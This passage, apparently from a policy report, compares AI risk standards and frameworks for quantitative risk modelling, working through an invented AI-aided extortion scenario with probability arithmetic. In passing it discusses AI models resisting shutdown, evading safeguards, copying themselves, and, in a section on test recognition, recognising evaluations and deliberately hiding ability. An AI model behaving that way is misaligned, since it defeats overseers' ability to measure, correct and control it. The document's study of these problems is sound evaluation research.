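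The factors a scenario omits matter as much as the steps it includes. If the model makes attempts cheaper, criminal groups will probably make more of them. If attempts doubled to 400 and the success rate stayed the same, the harm would also double, but an analyst who studied only the success rate would report no increase.

### Deliberate attacks

The ASME/ANS standard explicitly excludes only accidents caused by "purposeful human-induced security threats" such as sabotage and terrorism. The extortion example consists entirely of deliberate attacks, so an AI standard can't use the nuclear text for it.

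The exclusion matters because a diesel generator that fails 1 time in 50 does so at random, while criminals look for the weakest companies and try another approach if a safeguard blocks the first. A success rate from last year's attempts may therefore become inaccurate as soon as the developer acts on it. The nuclear structure of starting events, branching steps and conditional probabilities still works for attacks, but it would need new rules for modelling how attackers choose targets, how they adapt and how many of them there are.

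The exclusion's wording covers human attackers but not loss of control, such as a model resisting shutdown. But if the model can detect and evade safeguards, it presents the analyst with much the same problem as a criminal does.

Drafters could build on a definition in the Code. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This is close to what a risk model needs, because an analyst can ask how often such a group would succeed. However, the definition concerns people trying to steal the AI model, and the glossary has no matching definition for people who misuse a model after its release.

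### Which harms the analyst has to consider

ISO/IEC 23894 starts risk identification with the assets that could be damaged. The contents list of the Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), puts assets and their value first, followed by risk sources, potential events and outcomes, controls, and consequences. Deussen's outline includes the assets of individuals and society as well as the organisation's, so an AI developer could list the extorted companies' money and data.

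The guidance is weaker on who might do the damage. Deussen's slide on the causes of AI risk has seven entries:

- the level of automation;
- lack of transparency and explainability;
- the complexity of the environment;
- life cycle issues;
- hardware issues;
- technology readiness;
- machine learning issues.

All seven describe the system or its surroundings. An analyst could work through the list conscientiously without once thinking of a criminal.

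NIST lists twelve risks in the Profile: information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; confabulation (false content that a model presents confidently); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias; problems in how people interact with AI; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and poorly understood components from suppliers.

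NIST's list of risks is a sensible checklist but a poor basis for adding up risk. NIST explains that it labels each risk by its outcome, by what it affects or by its source. Environmental impacts are outcomes, for example, while a supplier's component is a source of many possible outcomes. One extortion attempt could fall under both information security and data privacy if the attackers leak customer files, and an analyst who added up losses by heading would count it twice.

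NIST also limited the list to risks that had empirical evidence in July 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Loss of control has no entry of its own. On CBRN weapons, the Profile relies on research finding that language models of the time gave minimal help beyond a search engine, and findings like this go out of date quickly. The Code is more cautious. Under its recital on the precautionary principle, providers should extrapolate trends in adoption and research when they identify risks.

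Measure 2.1 of the Code combines a fixed list with an open one. Every signatory has to consider four specified systemic risks:

- CBRN attacks or accidents that the model enables;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model enables;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

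For the open list, the provider starts from five broad types of risk, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The appendix lists 37 possible sources, including 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behaviour and 13 other factors such as access to tools. The 200 attempts would belong under one of these other factors, which includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

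This is the most thorough of the official lists, but it has no numerical boundaries. Cyber offence, for example, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Two providers could disagree in good faith about whether a higher success rate in 200 attempts on mid-sized companies qualifies, and the provider that decided it didn't would never analyse the scenario.

SaferAI's raters look for much the same risk areas as the Code. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four risk areas. OpenAI scored highest, at 63%, on covering known risks and justifying exclusions, partly because it divides loss of control into narrower categories, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests.

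### From a named risk to a sequence of steps

Nobody can assign a probability to a heading such as "cyber offence" until someone turns it into a sequence of events. Measure 2.2 of the Code requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, and uses the same word for their number and level of detail. The glossary adds little, defining a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". A provider could therefore call its work appropriate whether it wrote one paragraph on cyber offence or mapped forty branching paths.

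Measure 3.3 goes further by requiring signatories to model each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art, building on their scenarios and the information they have gathered. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Of the three official texts, this one comes closest to requiring a PRA.

The strictness of Measure 3.3 depends on the meaning of "state of the art", which the European Commission's text defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The measure could become more demanding over time, since a provider will find it harder to defend a loose narrative once others have published numerical risk models. But a reviewer has to decide where the forefront lies before judging whether a provider has reached it. The Code refers providers to an appendix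 with quality requirements for model tests, but Measure 3.3 refers to no appendix and names no method.

MAP 5.1 of the Profile calls for organisations to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, but the actions suggested under it are narrower. One action, to "enumerate and rank risks based on their likelihood and potential impact", is close to what a quantitative standard would require. However, it deals with content provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and whether anybody has altered it, so it would suit a deepfake better than an extortion attempt. This emphasis reflects the focus of NIST's public working group, which concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure.

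Another action under MAP 5.1 is to profile threats and outline vulnerabilities and how likely they are to occur. This covers extortion, but no MAP action requires the analyst to set out the steps between a threat and a loss.

SaferAI's criteria do require this. To earn full credit for its method, a developer must commit to a structured process that breaks each pathway into "discrete, measurable steps". The checklist names suitable techniques, including event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one event and branches according to whether each later step succeeds. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Developers who consult experts should also explain how they obtained the experts' views. A reviewer could check each of these points in an analyst's file.

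Developers score poorly on risk modelling as a whole. Meta scores highest, at 41%, followed by xAI at 31% and Anthropic at 29%. The other nine score between 4% and 18%.

Meta says in its framework that it maps causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome, and it publishes a threat scenario for each one. One scenario resembles the extortion example: a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, ending in ransom or theft. Meta specifies the target's defences, which is a good start. It also says the attack costs "significantly less" than services on the black market or takes a short time, but a second analyst would have to guess how much less or how short. The scenario ends with the attacker's success and doesn't define the resulting loss.

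xAI describes the development of a biological or chemical weapon in five steps, which Stelling and colleagues consider the only actual risk model in any of the frameworks. Its 31% is nevertheless fragile. Under the criteria's weights, about 20 points come from publishing risk models and 10 from outside validation, while the method contributes less than one. Readers can see the steps but can't tell how xAI arrived at them or whether it looked for other paths.

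No developer publishes a probability or severity for its scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but neither company clearly connects these ratings to a described path to harm.

### Leaving things out

Every analysis leaves something out, and a reviewer needs to know whether the analyst had a good reason. Under SaferAI's criterion on exclusions, a developer can justify excluding a risk with academic literature, disclosed internal analysis or the judgment of named outside experts. It earns further credit by explaining what would make it start monitoring that risk. Only OpenAI (50%), Anthropic (25%) and G42 (25%) score above 10% on this criterion.

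Cohere explains why it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves. It argues that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm use immature methods and often lack clear threat models. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10%, which seems fair, because a shortage of good studies makes an estimate of the risk uncertain but doesn't make the risk small.

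OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for which risks they track, and Stelling and colleagues list "measurable" among them. A developer that applied this criterion strictly would overlook the risks it understands least. The Profile has a better rule in action MS-1.1-009, where NIST suggests that organisations document every risk they can't measure quantitatively and explain why they can't. A reviewer can check an organisation's files for this documentation, so the rule could go into a quantitative standard almost unchanged.

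Another of NIST's suggested actions, documenting foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, works less well. The organisation has to judge the size of each risk before it knows what to document, and it doesn't have to record the uses it judges tolerable. A reviewer would never see the uses that the organisation had wrongly judged tolerable.

None of the four sources has a numerical rule for dropping minor scenarios. Suppose the extortion analysts find 60 variants of their main scenario and drop any that would add less than 1% to the expected loss. If each variant would add 0.5%, they drop all 60, which together would have added 30%. A sound rule therefore needs a second limit, on the combined contribution of all dropped scenarios. It should also compare the dropped scenarios with the risk of the model under study, because a fixed threshold can exceed the total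 risk of a safer system, as NRC staff found with new reactors.

### Searching for unfamiliar risks

An analyst can't give a reason for omitting something nobody has thought of, so SaferAI's raters look for a pre-release process dedicated to finding unknown risks or new paths to known ones. The framework should explain what time, access and expertise the searchers have, and outsiders should search as well as internal staff. Nine of the twelve developers score 0%, Amazon scores 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA each score 7%.

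These scores don't prove that developers never look for novel risks, because the raters counted only frameworks. In a 2022 paper, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of targets. Some developers also score better on monitoring for novel risks after release, with Meta at 63% and G42 and Cohere at 25% each. Monitoring may be enough for a new kind of fraud, which a developer can respond to after the first cases, but it would be a poor way to learn about a new route to a biological weapon.

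The official texts mention searching for unforeseen risks but don't define how much searching is enough. The Code requires open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviours, and NIST suggests red-teaming and role-playing exercises to find unforeseen failures. A standard should also copy SaferAI's criterion that developers update their risk models when testers find a new risk or pathway. No developer scores above 10% on this criterion.

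Nobody can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, but a standard could require an estimate of how many are missing. Two teams could draw up lists separately and compare them. Suppose each team finds 20 paths to the extortion loss and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's paths, so it may have found about half of all paths, which suggests a total of around 40. Together the teams found 30 different paths, so perhaps 10 are missing from both lists. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all paths are equally easy to find. Analysts with similar training tend to notice the same things, so the real number of missing paths is probably higher.

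### Steps that depend on one another

Even with the right steps, an analyst can get the wrong answer by treating them as independent. Suppose, to show the arithmetic, that half of the 200 extortion attempts are against well-defended companies and half against poorly defended ones:

| | Attempts per year | Chance of a break-in | Chance that a break-in causes the loss | Successful attempts per year |
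|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended companies | 100 | 4% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Poorly defended companies | 100 | 16% | 60% | 9.6 |

The total is 10 successful attempts a year. Averaging each column across companies before multiplying underestimates this. The averages are a 10% chance of a break-in and a 35% chance of loss, which multiply to 3.5%, or 7 successful attempts a year. The true figure is higher because most break-ins happen at the companies least able to cope with them, so the chance of loss once a group has broken in is 50%.

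Steps can also be linked because attackers use the same AI model in each. If the model is better at helping them break in than the developer's tests suggested, it is probably also better than expected at helping them afterwards, so the errors in the two estimates are likely to be in the same direction.

The official texts mention related problems. Deussen's outline includes a decision on how to take account of "combinations and sequences of multiple risks", and the Code lists the ability to trigger other systemic risks among the features a provider should consider. Both concern links between separate risks. NIST warns in the Profile's overview of risks that many organisations relying on the same model could suffer correlated failures, but no MAP action includes calculating the effect. SaferAI's event trees and fault trees can represent dependence, but the checklist doesn't require the analyst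 to look for it. None of the four would require an analyst to check for shared dependencies, such as two generators using the same fuel tank.

### Verdicts on scenarios and risk models

The verdicts for ISO/IEC 23894 rest on its headings and Deussen's outline, and those for the Profile mainly on its MAP actions.

| Demand | ISO/IEC 23894 | The Profile | The Code | SaferAI criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
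| A defined harm | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A list of starting events | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| The steps in between | Partial | Absent | Partial | Present |
| Reasons for omissions | Partial | Present | Partial | Present |
| A numerical rule for dropping scenarios | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A test of completeness | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
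| Treatment of dependent steps | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Overall** | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The Profile's "present" rating is narrow because MS-1.1-009 applies only to risks that an organisation has identified but can't measure. The Code is rated "partial" for omissions because signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, but Measures 2.1 and 2.2 don't require a written reason for each risk or scenario they drop. SaferAI's criteria come closest to text that a standard could use, but a developer could satisfy them with a carefully drawn event tree that ends in an undefined "severe harm".

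## Test results and other evidence behind the numbers

A finished scenario record still lacks numbers. In the extortion example, the analysts need to know how many attempts criminal groups make, how often an attempt succeeds without the AI model, and how much more often it succeeds with the model. Police reports, insurance claims and company surveys can help estimate the first two. The third is harder to estimate for a model that hasn't been released.

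Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out SaferAI's way of building numerical risk models, consider four kinds of evidence about what a model adds:

- benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers can run cheaply on any model;
- red-teaming by experts;
- uplift studies, also called human uplift trials;
- incident reports on real events to which an AI system contributed.

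Red-teaming and uplift studies provide the most informative evidence, but they are expensive, and their results apply only to the model tested, which newer models soon replace. There are still too few reports of AI incidents for statistical analysis. The researchers therefore rely mainly on benchmarks, which are the least direct evidence of real harm, and use expert judgement to estimate how benchmark results relate to that harm.

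For the baseline, they use historical rates and case studies, which an outside specialist then reviews. To test this review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

Under Measure 3.1 of the Code, signatories gather evidence from outside the test lab that doesn't depend on a particular model, using methods such as forecasts, expert panels and reviews of incident databases, to whatever depth is "appropriate". Developers' own frameworks contain little on this. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies 10% or less for monitoring outside factors such as attackers' abilities. Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%.

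### What the Code requires of a model test

Appendix 3 of the Code is the most detailed official text on testing. It applies to the full risk assessment a provider carries out before placing a model on the market, but not to lighter tests during development. Separate parts cover outside evaluators and tests of safeguards.

Appendix 3.1 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose the extortion analysts count how often the model breaks into simulated company networks. The test has internal validity if the count accurately measures the model's ability to break into those networks, which it wouldn't if the model had seen the solutions in training. It has external validity if the result also holds for real companies, which it may not if nobody defends the simulated networks. It is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results with the same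 data, code and conditions.

The European Commission's glossary gives eleven examples of how a provider might demonstrate internal validity, including repeated runs under different conditions and close inspection of what the model did. All eleven are optional, so a reviewer has no clear basis for objecting if a provider used only two.

Appendix 3.2 covers model elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities. A model may fail when a tester types a plain request but succeed when a criminal group gives it hacking tools, more computing time and extra training. Providers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the relevant scenario and test the model with the kind of tools it will have in normal use.

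This is close to a supporting requirement, because a reviewer can compare the testers' tools and budget with the attackers'. That comparison is possible only if the scenario describes the attackers. The extortion record has no information on the groups' money, tools or skills, so it would not allow the comparison.

SaferAI's raters look for the same match between testers and attackers. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several elicitation strategies in detail, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they repeat their tests, including OpenAI, which had the highest elicitation score but made no commitment about when to test. The Code leaves the timing of the lighter tests to each provider, which must describe and justify its own trigger points.

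Appendix 3.4 lists suitable qualifications for testers, such as a relevant PhD, a published test method that others use or have peer-reviewed, or three years' work in the field. It also requires that testers have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough engineering support to find software bugs that would lower the model's score.

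They also need time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is one of the few concrete numbers in the appendix. That minimum is generous for an automated benchmark but short for an uplift study, which, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), can take months to plan, run and analyse.

### How many trials are enough

"Large enough sample sizes" is the first of the glossary's eleven examples, and the Code doesn't define "enough". A quantitative standard could.

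Suppose the model attacks 300 simulated networks and never breaks in. The observed break-in rate is zero, but the analysts shouldn't enter zero in the risk model. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a break-in would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and smaller at any higher rate. The 95% upper bound on the break-in rate is therefore about 1%. For n independent trials in which the event never occurs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

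| Trials without a break-in | 95% upper bound on the rate | Break-ins a year at that rate, from 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

Even if the simulated networks were exactly like real ones, 300 clean trials would not rule out two break-ins a year. Whether that is good enough depends on how much this step contributes to the total risk, so a standard should base the number of trials on the decision rather than require 300 for every test.

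The trials also have to be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 networks make 300 trials, but if the model does much the same thing in every run on a given network, they provide little more information than 30 trials, and the bound rises back towards 9.5%.

A short supporting requirement could add steps that the Code's wording does not require: "For each tested rate, record the number of independent trials, the number of failures and the 95% upper bound, and carry that uncertainty into the risk model."

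### What NIST and ISO/IEC add

NIST's Profile lists some useful actions under its measure function, such as checking claims about a model's abilities with empirically validated methods and avoiding extrapolation from narrow or anecdotal tests. The most technical action is to build measurement error models, which examine whether a metric captures what it is supposed to, and to document the metric's bias or statistical variance. The Profile doesn't set a sample size or specify how to report the uncertainty.

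NIST has since gone further in separate documents, including a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, released on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reported that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

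The statistics are in a second document, NIST AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* summarised on 19 February 2026. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Testers often confuse the two. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A risk analyst nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because the networks criminals attack will not be the exact ones in the test.

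NIST staff analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks, using a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method also shows how much scores vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but they answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other.

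For attacks, how a model's successes are spread across targets and tries can matter more than its average success rate. Suppose a model breaks into simulated networks 10% of the time. If it always succeeds against one network in ten and never against the others, trying again doesn't help an attacker. If it has a 10% chance on every try against any network, ten independent tries give a 65% chance of getting in. An analyst who sees only the 10% average can't tell which case applies.

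AI 800-3 is the best available text for the statistical part of a standard, but it covers the accuracy of test scores, not the harm they imply. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives, so it is unlikely to produce a common rule either. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, published international guidance that builds on AI 800-2 and leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

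ISO/IEC 23894 covers very little of this. It adopts ISO 31000's principle that organisations should use the best available information and allow for its limits. It has no counterpart to Appendix 3, and an organisation could follow it by running a careful experiment or by holding a short discussion.

### From a test score to a probability

If the model now completes 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, the analysts still don't know whether a criminal group's chance of breaking into a mid-sized company rises from 10% to 11% or to 40%. A rule for converting benchmark scores into such probabilities is the main thing missing from all four sources.

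*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling benchmark results "observed frequencies" because the word "probability" can lead people to apply them outside the test. It also recommends adjusting the results for how common the tested situation is in real use. In its example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm. If 5 in 10,000 real requests are of this kind, about 1 in 100,000 requests overall would be about self-harm and not refused (0.022 × 0.0005). This adjustment works when the test resembles the real event. Multiplying by prevalence isn't enough for a hacking exercise, because hacking is only one part of a successful extortion.

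Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to convert benchmark results into a risk estimate for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large US company by email and now has to develop and deploy malware. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success at 25% without an AI model. The researchers asked experts how using a model would change that chance.

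They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five exercises, with solve times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts assumed that it was the hardest exercise the model could solve, and estimated the group's chance of success. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and estimating alone, five minutes in discussion and two and a half minutes revising. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people. The discussion lets the experts clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree.

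The researchers invited twenty experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading it. The remaining five had worked in two separate groups:

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
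| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

The most important result is the split behind the 58% average in the last row. The five estimates were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, so nobody gave an answer near the average. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and that a model this good would supply it. Group B thought that the exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware development is messy. Both groups had the same test results but disagreed about how to interpret them, so a higher score on the same benchmark wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

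The estimates may also reflect fewer than five independent opinions. On the fourth exercise, one member of Group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after a discussion with colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether "can solve" meant once or every time.

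SaferAI's later method fixes several of these problems. It says a model "can solve" a task if the model succeeds more than nine times in ten. This can be tested, but showing it with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in 29 independent trials. Experts first practise on calibration questions. They then give a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and state how confident they are in that range.

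One risk model takes each expert up to a month of part-time work. To save time, Murray, Barrett and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts and averaged its answers. This takes far less work, but the five simulated experts probably share the model's blind spots, so a standard should not count them as five experts.

Newer work has not yet produced a rule for converting benchmark scores into estimates of uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes training a statistical model on past uplift studies to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new human studies only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. This is probably the most promising way to get such a rule, but it needs many more uplift studies than a developer is likely to have for any one risk.

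*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from cyberattacks aided by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. It explicitly assumes that the model doesn't help the most sophisticated attackers much, so it sets their success rates low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected probability distributions of harm over five years from 272 experts in 37 countries. Its estimates concern whole categories of risk, so they can't show how much risk one new model adds.

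The Code lets a provider skip the conversion in one case. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an older safe model on relevant benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error". With 100 tasks and scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about 14 percentage points if their results are independent. A provider would need a far larger benchmark, or a careful task-by-task comparison, before calling the margin negligible.

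For now, a standard could regulate how analysts convert test scores without prescribing the result. It could require them to record the test, the conversion, the people or data the conversion is based on, and every expert's estimate. When experts split into camps, as they did here, it could also require analysts to run the risk model separately for each camp. Drafters could adapt the nuclear standard's general rules on expert judgement.

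### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, examined whether models can tell the two apart by showing twelve models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which.

They scored the answers by how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of the three large commercial developers beat its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could also distinguish test prompts from real ones using each model's internal signals, in all six models they studied.

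Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognised a test when asked, not whether recognising it changed their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work from the same year by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also describes an outside evaluator declining to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. This evidence supports treating recognition as a possible source of error, but it doesn't provide a correction factor.

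The error can make a model look safer than it is, because it might hide an ability, or more dangerous, because it might behave worse than usual when it detects that a simulation has no real consequences. Hidden ability is the more dangerous case for the 300 trials. If a model held back in 80% of them, only 60 would be informative, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 5%. If it held back in all of them, the trials would provide no information about its ability, and running 3,000 wouldn't help.

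Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during tests, including deliberate underperformance, but it sets no measure of the remaining risk. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a recognition score beside each test result. A standard could adopt this recommendation immediately if it also specified the method, because they found that poorly chosen questions can make a model seem less aware than it is.

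### Verdicts on evidence

| Demand | ISO/IEC 23894 | The Profile | The Code | SaferAI criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reproducible tests | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Elicitation matched to misusers | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Qualified testers and enough time | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial |
| A fixed interval for repeating tests | Absent | Partial | Partial | Present |
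| Statistical bounds on tested rates | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| A rule from test score to probability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Structured expert elicitation | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| A check for test recognition | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| **Overall** | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The Code's rating of "present" for testers and time is generous, because the qualifications it lists are indicative and the 20 days are an example. NIST's 2026 documents aren't part of the Profile, so they don't change its column. If they counted, AI 800-3 would change the rating for statistical bounds to "present" for benchmark tests.

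## Estimating probability and severity

Once the analysts have a scenario and some evidence for each step, they can calculate a loss. Suppose they estimate from the evidence on extortion that there are 200 attempts a year, that 2% succeed without the AI model and 5% with it, and that successful attempts cause an average loss of €5 million each.

- Without the model: 200 × 0.02 × €5 million = €20 million a year.
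- With the model: 200 × 0.05 × €5 million = €50 million a year.

The model therefore adds €30 million a year. The analysts trust the 5% estimate least, because they had to infer it from test scores. If the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 9%, the annual loss with the model is €30 million to €90 million, of which the model adds €10 million to €70 million.

That range describes the analysts' uncertainty about the average year, but losses also vary by chance from year to year. Even if the rate were exactly 5% and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the number of successes would fall between 4 and 16 in roughly 19 years out of 20, so the loss in a single year could easily be €20 million or €80 million. Better evidence could narrow the range for the rate but wouldn't remove this variation. A reader who sees only "€20 million to €80 million" can't tell whether it describes uncertainty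 about the average or variation between years.

### What the official texts require

Clause 6.4.3 of ISO/IEC 23894, on risk analysis, has separate subclauses on assessing consequences and assessing likelihood, so an organisation that follows it considers both. The organisation chooses its own scale earlier, when it sets its risk criteria. ISO 31000 lists time-related factors among the things to consider at that stage, but it doesn't prescribe a time period.

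NIST has published a table that matches this document to its own framework. The table places all of clause 6.4.3 under the map function and lists the subclauses on consequences and likelihood again under measure. The closest match in the Profile is MAP 5.1, which covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. The two documents give much the same instruction, without a method of calculation.

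The Profile's action on ranking risks by likelihood and impact would not fill the gap even if NIST extended it beyond content provenance, because a ranking doesn't show how large each risk is. If extortion adds €30 million a year and deepfake fraud comes second, the ranking is the same whether the fraud adds €29 million or €300,000.

Measure 3.4 of the Code is firmer. Signatories have to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, with methods that are at least state of the art. The European Commission's text then leaves the format open. A provider may use a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The measure has three examples:

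- a one-word score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a pair of verbal ratings, such as an unlikely probability and a high impact;
- a pair of numerical ranges, "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage".

The extortion analysts could report that the model adds €10 million to €70 million a year, or just report "moderate", and either answer would fit the format. The one-word score is hard to reconcile with the measure's opening sentence, which requires two quantities.

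A provider that reports an estimate of "moderate" still has to show that it used a state-of-the-art method to reach it, and a regulator could challenge the provider on this point. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. Until the field or the AI Office settles the question, there is little agreement on what the strictest words in Measure 3.4 require.

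The measure still improves on what companies were doing. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who gave feedback on the drafts, argued in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds instead of estimating risk. Under the measure, even a provider that writes only "moderate" has to consider how likely the harm is.

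Words can also convey numbers if the writer defines them in advance. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the probability yardstick from UK government intelligence assessments, on which a "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40% to 50%. Readers may disagree with a rating on that scale, but they know what probability it means. A standard could allow verbal ratings if their numerical meanings were defined in advance, with a second scale for severity.

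### What the word "moderate" leaves out

An estimate must come with at least six details before a second analyst can check it or compare it with another. Changing any of them can change the extortion figure or its meaning, even if the AI model stays the same. The numbers in the table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Detail | Effect in the extortion example |
|---|---|
| Units | The harm is €50 million a year or 10 companies a year. A biological scenario would need deaths or illnesses as well. |
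| Time period | An extra €30 million a year becomes €90 million if the model stays on the market for three years and nothing else changes. |
| Exposed population | Ten successes a year among 20,000 companies is a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each. Among 2,000 companies it is 1 in 200. |
| Baseline | The model adds €30 million compared with no model. If criminals already have a rival model that gives them a 4% success rate, it adds €10 million. |
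| Uncertainty | The extra loss is €30 million, or somewhere between €10 million and €70 million. |
| Addition across scenarios | The same model may also help with invoice fraud and data theft, and the total could be several times the extortion figure. |

A developer can lower its estimate more through its choice of baseline than through any other honest choice. Both figures in that row are correct, but they measure different things. A company deciding whether its own release makes things worse will want the comparison with the rival model. A government assessing how much harm AI causes will want the comparison with no model, because if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can report a small increase while the total keeps growing. A standard could require developers to report both figures.

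The range of 3% to 9% covers the uncertainty in only one input, and carrying the uncertainty in all of them through the calculation takes more work. Suppose the analysts are 90% confident that each of three inputs (the number of attempts, the increase in the success rate and the loss per success) is within a factor of two of their best guess. The extra loss would be €240 million, eight times the central figure, if all three were at the top of their ranges, and under €4 million if all three were at the bottom.

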